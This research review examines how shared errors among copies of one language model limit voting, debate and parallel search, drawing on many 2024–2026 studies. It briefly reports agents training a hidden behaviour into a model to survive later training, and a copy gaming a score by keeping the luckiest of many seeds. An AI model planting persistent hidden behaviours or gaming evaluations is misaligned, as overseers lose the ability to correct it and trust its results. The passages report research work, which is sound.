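The usual method gives two copies the same questions and records a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The correlation between the two lists is called the phi coefficient. Suppose each copy gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 9 questions. If both are wrong on 24, the correlation is

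(0.24 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.71

For a larger group, researchers average this over all the pairs.

Measuring how often copies share an error requires a set of questions with known answers. Repeating a single question shows only how closely the copies agree. If a hundred copies estimate that a bridge weighs between 900 and 1,100 tonnes, and it really weighs 10,000, the spread of their estimates does not show how far they all are from the truth.

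Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both kinds of dependence. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models, with 3 to 72 billion weights each, to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. They expressed each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question and a remainder specific to that answer. The remainders of two copies in the same team had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, as independent draws should. Across all questions, the full errors of two copies, which include the average error they share, had a correlation of 0.906.

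About nine tenths of the variation in the errors was common to every copy. Averaging the estimates of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79% if each error had kept its size but fallen at random above or below the true value. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this explained only about 17% of the shared variation.

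Because the correlation rises with the differences in difficulty between questions, it is most informative when two groups answer the same test.

A faulty test can also make errors look shared. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 problems. On one of these, all 37 chose the same answer, which was marked wrong, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Errors on multiple-choice tests can also come from a preference for one letter, which has no equivalent in invention. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, describes a small Llama model that answered "A" 81% of the time, so it tended to get questions right when the correct answer was A and wrong otherwise.

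Ali also tested whether some passes through a test did better than others on particular groups of questions. He found no sign of this in 12 sets of runs where every answer had its own random draws, so copies with the same prompt had no detectable specialties. Such differences did appear in two models when all the questions in a pass came with the same worked examples. One model was just copying the answer letters from the examples, but the other, Qwen2.5-7B, was not, and its passes agreed more on uncertain questions when they shared an example. This is narrow evidence, from one small model, that what a copy has read can change which questions it gets right.

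### A prediction market made of copies

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. An automatic market maker sold shares in both and set the price of each answer at

exp(*q*/100) / (exp(*q*/100) + exp(*q*′/100))

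where *q* is the number of shares sold in that answer and *q*′ the number sold in the other. The prices start at 0.50, and after sales of 100 shares in one answer its price is 0.73.

The copies traded in random order for three rounds. Each copy saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. It bought shares only if its confidence exceeded the price. Each copy started with $100 and carried its gains and losses across 50 questions, so accurate copies could bet more later.

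| Copies | Accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without a market | 70.2% | | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 0.655 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 0.684 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 0.668 | 1.48 |

Forty copies were no more accurate than five, or than one copy working alone. Most of the differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. The study's main estimate of the correlation between copies' errors is 0.696, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. This estimate covers only pairs of honest copies, and it comes from a larger set of markets, most of which also included copies told to bet against the truth.

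Begin and colleagues then compared models from different stages of training. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version after each stage.

| Model | Last stage of training | Error correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining | 0.36 | 58.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Fine-tuning on examples | 0.56 | 64.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Preference tuning (DPO) | 0.80 | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B | RLVR | 0.83 | 63.5% |
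| Tulu 3 70B | Fine-tuning on examples | 0.47 | 67.9% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Preference tuning (DPO) | 0.75 | 78.1% |

Preference tuning raised the correlation by 0.24 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger one. In another pair of models that differed only in preference tuning, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64, although the model with the lower correlation was barely better than chance. Begin and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is the main cause of the shared errors. Their results clearly show that it raises the correlation, but fine-tuning on examples seems to have added almost as much in the smaller model, about 0.20. That figure is less certain because the pretrained model needed examples in its prompt to answer at all.

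Training can raise the correlation between copies' mistakes without teaching them new misconceptions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of two-choice questions and guesses on the rest. It is right 80% of the time, and the correlation between copies is 0.375. If training then makes it settle on one answer to each question it used to guess, and half of those answers are right, its accuracy stays at 80% but the correlation rises to 1. Repeated attempts, checked with a reliable test, could find the right answer to every question before this training but would miss one in five afterwards.

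Raising the sampling temperature and varying the prompts both reduced the correlation. At temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, the correlation was 0.85, 0.65 and 0.54, and accuracy was similar at all three. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%, so much of that fall probably came from random mistakes. Giving ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy went from 70.4% to 73.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Random mistakes would have lowered accuracy, so the roles may have changed which questions each copy got right. The persona experiments described earlier did not measure this.

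The experiments tested models on questions chosen to provoke shared misconceptions. The main experiments used small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and only the comparison of training stages included a larger model.

### How much identical weights matter

Begin and colleagues also had four models answer the questions separately, without a market, so no copy could influence another. Their results and those of Fortuna and Bertalanič allow a direct comparison of copies of one model with different models on the same questions. The last two columns give the largest effective number any group could reach in an average.

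| Questions | Correlation, same model | Correlation, different models | Limit, same model | Limit, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Rough estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Identical weights raised the correlation by about 0.3 on both tests. Different models still shared many errors, so replacing copies with a mixture of models provides only part of the independence that separate people might offer. In the estimation study, mixtures of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

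*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The correlation between a model's ratings had no apparent relation to the model's size.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of different models, covering more than 350. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing independently among three equally likely wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

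The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so that two accurate models do not look alike merely because both are accurate. It is not a correlation and cannot be used in the formula for the effective number. As *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points out, it also treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may be more likely to choose them for that reason.

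*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a test in which nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

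How hard people found the pairs explained little of this correlation. Shuffling each model's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement reduced the average correlation to 0.06. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, at about 0.44 compared with 0.39. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

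On this task and two similar ones, ten human votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models' votes were worth. The ten human votes on each item were drawn from the answers of 100 people. By Kish's formula, the human figures imply a correlation between people of about 0.08 to 0.16.

This comparison favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of those 100 people chose, so most of them could never share an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids this problem by using forecasts of real events. Three models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters was typically 0.1 to 0.3. Those people answered other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both comparisons suggest that different models' errors are more alike than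 people's. The errors of copies of one model would presumably be even more alike.

### What reading one another adds

Copies that exchange answers can also converge because they influence each other, but this effect was small in the prediction market. The correlation between Llama copies was 0.59 when they answered separately and between 0.60 and 0.70 in the markets, so seeing the prices added at most about 0.1.

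*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* studies richer communication, with up to 30 copies answering and then revising twice. In one version, each copy read the others' answers and reasoning. In a second, it reread only its own. In a third, it read answers to unrelated problems, which controls for the effect of having more text in the context. The paper fits the correlation between answers in a team of *N* copies with the curve

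*cN*^(−β)

Here *c* sets the overall level of the correlation and β sets how quickly it falls as the team grows. When β is zero, the effective number of answers levels off at 1/*c*. When β is 0.25, the effective number keeps growing, but doubling it takes about 16 times as many copies. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic word problems with large numbers.

| What each copy read before revising | *c* | β | Effective number of answers, 30 copies |
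|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answers only) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 4.7 (from the curve) |
| Its own answer | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.1 |
| Answers to unrelated problems | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.4 |
| The other copies' answers | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.8 |

Because they shared weights, thirty copies gave the equivalent of only about five different answers before communicating, and fewer than two after they read one another's answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, their first answers were equivalent to only about 1.1 different answers, so communication could remove almost no variety.

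Many of the different answers to the arithmetic problems were different wrong numbers. The correlation in whether copies were right or wrong was 0.69 among copies that reread their own work and 0.91 among copies that read one another's. Averaging thirty copies was therefore equivalent to averaging only 1.4 independent attempts in the first group and 1.1 in the second, even though the first group's answers were much more varied.

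The paper also separates the effect of communication from that of questions that are hard for every copy. It measures difficulty by the success rate of the first answers and calculates how much correlation remains after accounting for it. The results show that communication creates dependence beyond what difficulty explains. On the multiple-choice questions, the remaining correlation was 0.74 after copies read other copies' answers, 0.33 after they reread their own and 0.04 after they read unrelated ones.

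Copies that exchanged answers corrected far more errors than they introduced, but their teams were no more accurate than teams whose copies revised privately. On the arithmetic problems, a vote of thirty copies was right 26.4% of the time after they read one another's answers and 28.2% after they reread their own.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found an even clearer contrast in the estimation questions, where three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but changed the error that all copies shared by less than 1%. Losing that spread would hurt a search, because a search needs some copies to get closer to the truth than others.

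Long interaction might also change copies in ways unrelated to the topic they discuss. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested this with a 122-billion-weight Qwen model. In each run, eight copies each received one of two private briefs about how to divide a budget. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds, while others did not talk. All copies took a short personality questionnaire before and after.

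The copies that talked changed their questionnaire answers by about 0.18 points more per trait. Copies that spent the same number of rounds writing alone showed about three quarters of that extra change, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from having a long history in the context, regardless of who wrote it.

This experiment measured answers to personality questions instead of errors, and it does not show that talking made the copies more alike in general. The correlation between copies in the same run ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At the highest value, eight copies would count as about four independent ones. But some traits moved in the same direction in all eight separate runs on a topic. Copies that go through similar experiences separately may therefore change in similar ways, which would limit how much their separate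 histories make them differ.

### What shared blind spots cost a search

The effective numbers near 1.4 apply to averages and votes, so they greatly understate what many copies can do in a search with a reliable test. Shared blind spots still lower the chance that at least one copy succeeds.

To see by how much, suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average, and the success rate varies across problems according to the beta distribution that Bay and Yearick used. The first correlation below is a middle value from the range for human forecasters. The others come from the study of common misconceptions, first for different models and then for copies of one model.

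| Correlation | At least one success in 10 | In 1,000 | In 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (people) | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.40 (different models) | 31% | 65% | 87% |
| 0.68 (copies of one model) | 19% | 35% | 53% |

On these assumptions, a thousand people would solve far more problems than a million copies. The copies would do better if each were more capable than a person, but the table assumes the same average for all three groups. The correlations also come from tests of knowledge, estimation and forecasting. No one has measured the correlation between attempts at unsolved technical problems, where a proof or a design can fail in many more ways than a choice between two answers.

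The experiments support two ways of using copies in a search. One is to have them work separately and share their results only after testing them, because exchanging untested answers removes variety without correcting shared errors. The other is to give them different roles or reading material. In the prediction market, different roles lowered the correlation between copies from 0.60 to 0.44. If roles had the same effect on attempts at an invention, and the average success rate stayed at 10%, the chance of at least one success among a thousand copies would rise from 43% to 60%.

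## Observations of copies working in parallel on research and engineering

AI companies and research groups run teams of copies on software and research projects that last for days. These projects are less controlled than laboratory tests, but the copies choose their own approaches, build on earlier work and test the results. The effect of their shared weights depends heavily on whether the copies work on different problems or all attempt the same one.

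### Different problems and a single problem

When each worker takes a different problem, the expected number of solutions is the sum of the workers' chances of success, whether or not their results are correlated. Correlation matters when several workers attempt the same problem.

In the earlier hypothetical example, copies succeed half the time on one problem in five and never on the rest, while separate people each have a 10% chance of solving any given problem. The table shows how many problems 100 workers would solve on average.

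| Arrangement | Separate people | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 problems, one worker on each | 10 | 10 |
| 10 problems, ten workers on each | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 problem, 100 workers on it | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Copies that each work on a different problem solve as many problems as separate people of the same average ability. When ten copies work on each problem, they solve less than a third as many as the same number of people would. An organization with many unrelated problems can therefore spread copies across them and lose nothing on average from their shared weights, but one that needs a single invention bears the full loss.

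### A compiler written by 16 copies

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes an engineering project that began with many separate problems and ended with a single large one. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of about $20,000. The finished program could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

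The copies had no manager. Before starting a task, a copy created a file to reserve it, and any other copy that tried to reserve that task had to choose another. This worked well while the compiler was failing many different tests, because each copy could fix a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each copy worked on compiling a different small program, such as the database SQLite.

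The copies could not divide the work of compiling the Linux kernel in this way. Every copy met the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 copies did not help. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the new compiler had mishandled some of the selected files, so copies could work on different bugs in different files.

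Human engineers would very probably have hit the same bug. A faulty compiler fails at the same point in the kernel no matter who runs it, and later bugs stay hidden until someone fixes the first. A human team might have given the bug to one person and avoided the duplicate fixes, but the others would still have had to wait. The episode is therefore better evidence about tasks that can't be divided among workers than about the effects of identical weights.

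Shared weights probably had more effect on which tasks the copies chose. Carlini reports that a copy usually picked the "next most obvious" problem. Copies of one model are likely to find the same problem obvious. The copies reserved tasks, which prevented duplicate work, but Carlini does not report how often two copies tried to reserve the same task.

The copies also shared some limitations. To start on ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes, and the compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes. No copy solved this, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Another 16 copies of the same model might well have failed too.

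### Repeated attempts at open mathematics problems

Open problems in mathematics are a better test of repetition, because a program can check each proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. All were unsolved in August 2026, and Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean within $300 and 72 hours. With one attempt at each problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

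Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts brought Astra's total to five. For these attempts, Epoch AI, the research organization behind the benchmark, used larger budgets and varied the agent's set-up, so they were not exact repeats. The last column of the table gives Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression of how many of the solutions used distinct arguments.

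| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 3 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1 |

Repetition does not fully explain the three additional solutions, because they all cost more than $300. Astra disproved Problem 1 in the original run, without repetition, for $405. The software had measured spending at an older model's lower prices, which let attempts go over the limit, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the Problem 1 solution from the score.

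Problem 548 is better evidence that repeated attempts help. The attempt in the original run cost at least $545 and failed, while another attempt succeeded for $363, though possibly with a different set-up. Problem 571 cost $617, more than any failed attempt in the original run.

The original 68 attempts solved three problems, if problem 1 counts, and about 130 further attempts solved two more. The original run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. For someone who would value a solution to any of these problems, a first attempt at a new problem was worth more than another attempt at an old one.

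Astra's successes were concentrated on a few problems. It attempted 61 problems at least twice, making 192 attempts in all. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems it solved and failed in all 172 attempts at the other 56. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would have been spread over about 13 problems.

These counts imply a correlation of about 0.67 between attempts at the same problem, close to the 0.68 for copies of one model answering questions about common misconceptions. The estimate is rough because it depends on only five solved problems and on attempts with different budgets and set-ups. It also does not isolate the effect of shared weights, since some problems are harder for everyone.

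An older model, GPT-5 Pro, gives a similar figure. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of the model on 48 difficult problems with known answers solved six each, for a total of eight different problems. Both runs solved four of the same problems, while unrelated runs would be expected to share fewer than one, so the correlation between them was 0.62. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported 32 runs of GPT-5 on the wider FrontierMath benchmark and concluded that 100 more would not solve many new problems.

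Repeated solutions to the same problem varied more than these correlations might suggest. Astra's twelve solutions to problems 1, 74 and 126 used seven distinct arguments, although judging which proofs are different is partly subjective. Copies of one model can therefore reach the same result in different ways, at least on problems the model solves reliably.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra had failed to solve 12 of those 17 in all of Epoch AI's reported attempts. A better model, more attempts or more computing power could each explain the difference.

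### Nine copies on one research problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that could share results through a forum and a store of code while they worked. The copies had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Each label was the weaker model's prediction of which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

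The score was the share of the performance gap recovered. It was 0 if the trained model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23.

One team of copies started with nine different, deliberately vague research directions, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. The team reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work. The copies in a second team all received the same prompt, without separate directions.

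Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training, combining several models and filtering the data. Wen and colleagues then calculated the entropy of the families in use at each stage, which reaches its maximum of 3.2 bits when each of the nine copies uses a different family. The team with a common prompt soon concentrated on a few families, including self-training, while the team with separate directions kept using a variety.

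The common-prompt team also made slower progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports only that the team's final score was almost triple the researchers' 0.23, which would be a little under 0.69. Despite its narrow range of ideas, the team clearly beat the researchers' score, but it finished well behind the other team.

Wen and colleagues describe only one team of each kind, so luck may account for some of the gap. The directions may have helped by suggesting good approaches as well as by making the copies differ. Because the copies on each team could read one another's findings, the experiment cannot separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of communication.

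An earlier test suggests that communication was not the only cause. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any work began, so there were no findings to share. The ideas were also heavily skewed toward certain directions, including self-training. More sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. They describe this as a preliminary result from development, and it does not show how narrow a human team's list would have been.

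Copies found several different methods that worked. Five of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe scored between 0.62 and 0.93. One relied on whether the strong model gave consistent answers when the two options were swapped, and another on whether similar examples had the same label. The researchers had expected many of the directions that led to the copies' successes to fail.

The best score probably overstates somewhat how well the copies did, because they could submit results for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, one copy trained models with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics data and 0.47 on new programming data, so much of the gain was real. But when the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

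### Teams with different starting ideas

Different starting points did not help in a later experiment that ran several teams of each kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to correct faults in small models, such as obeying jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers.

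An experiment on jailbreaks compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. In the first kind, the copies started with no human idea. In the second, all five copies started with the same human idea, and in the third, each copy started with a different one. The researchers sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured the entropy over eleven methods at a time.

The teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families, and the teams with one shared idea started at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families. The teams without a human idea finished with the highest average score, though the differences in score were within the margin of error.

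This result is stronger evidence than Wen and colleagues' comparison because it includes seven runs of each kind, but the task and instructions were different. Chen and colleagues gave each copy a complete human proposal to test first, then let it adopt any idea that worked better. A team can therefore start with varied ideas and still lose that variety once the copies see which methods score well.

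Teams working on other faults also converged. For sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken beliefs, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant research literature. Before the search began, four agents running another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, surveyed that literature, and all the copies read the survey. Human researchers who read the same papers might well converge too, but the experiment did not measure how much a human team's proposals would vary over a similar run.

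Convergence may be sensible if one family of methods works best. On two faults, the copies switched from fine-tuning on examples to preference optimization once the latter performed better. Across the ten faults, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, and how broadly they explored did not correlate with how well they did. But these results do not show what the abandoned approaches might have achieved with the same effort.

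Chen and colleagues explored this question by having a judge model rate how surprising each proposal was and letting copies test only those that scored above 60 out of 100. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The model could therefore produce more unusual methods than it normally proposed, and in this case they were competitive.

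With the filter, main benchmark results were better for sycophancy and about the same for power seeking. In a separate test using simulated conversations, the unusual method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. There was only one filtered run per fault, so these results are stronger evidence that novelty is possible than that it is valuable.

### Convergence between separate teams

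Teams can reach the same ideas without communicating with each other. In August 2026, researchers reran two projects that small teams of Claude agents had carried out. In one, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later training would not remove it. Both teams found that the official test was too easy, built their own harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

The other project was to gather evidence that Claude's opinions have influenced AI safety researchers. The first team used Claude Fable 5. The second used Claude Opus 4.8, had a different number of agents, and ran longer. Both teams examined the same evaluation software, calculated what share of its code changes Claude had written, and used this figure as their main evidence. The researchers had not suggested this idea.

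The two teams on each project worked separately, so messages between copies cannot explain these matches. The shared task explains some of the resemblance, and the similar training of the two Claude models might also explain some. Two reruns are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that starting a new team, or even changing to a related model, may produce fewer new ideas than the number of teams implies.

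### Sharing results during a search

Sharing results can help copies improve a method, although in laboratory tests, reading one another's answers made copies more alike. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a team working on sycophancy, the team achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%. This compares single runs, and repeated runs of the same arrangement differed by more than that. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings during development, and letting each copy search all the findings freely worked best.

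An early simulation illustrates how too much sharing could slow invention. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti, Risi and colleagues had six copies of a model play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. The copies had identical weights and instructions, so only random sampling and their differing histories could make them behave differently.

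A single copy explored about as well as a program that combined items at random, and less efficiently than a program that chose the items with the most further uses. Earlier research had found that this second strategy performed similarly to people. However, the program using it had access to the game's full list of valid combinations, while the model had to guess which combinations were valid.

Nisioti and colleagues then compared two kinds of group. In one, every copy saw what all the others had made. In the other, the copies worked in three pairs, with occasional visits between pairs. The groups split into pairs did better, as long as copies perfectly reproduced their neighbours' discoveries.

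The researchers attribute this to the way inventions build on one another. To make wool, a player needs both scissors and a sheep, which come from separate chains of combinations. If every copy follows the first discovery it sees, the whole group may develop one chain and neglect the other. Separate pairs can develop both chains, and a visit then brings the two items together.

The advantage depended on perfect copying, but the real copies often took time to reproduce what a neighbour had made. The game's designers also wrote its list of inventions in advance, and newer models may explore it better. But the same problem could affect a research team that shares a leaderboard, if its copies abandon a promising approach because another scores higher early on.

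None of these projects ran several teams with a forum and several without one while tracking the variety of their ideas. That comparison would help show how much of the convergence comes from communication and how much occurs even when the copies work alone.
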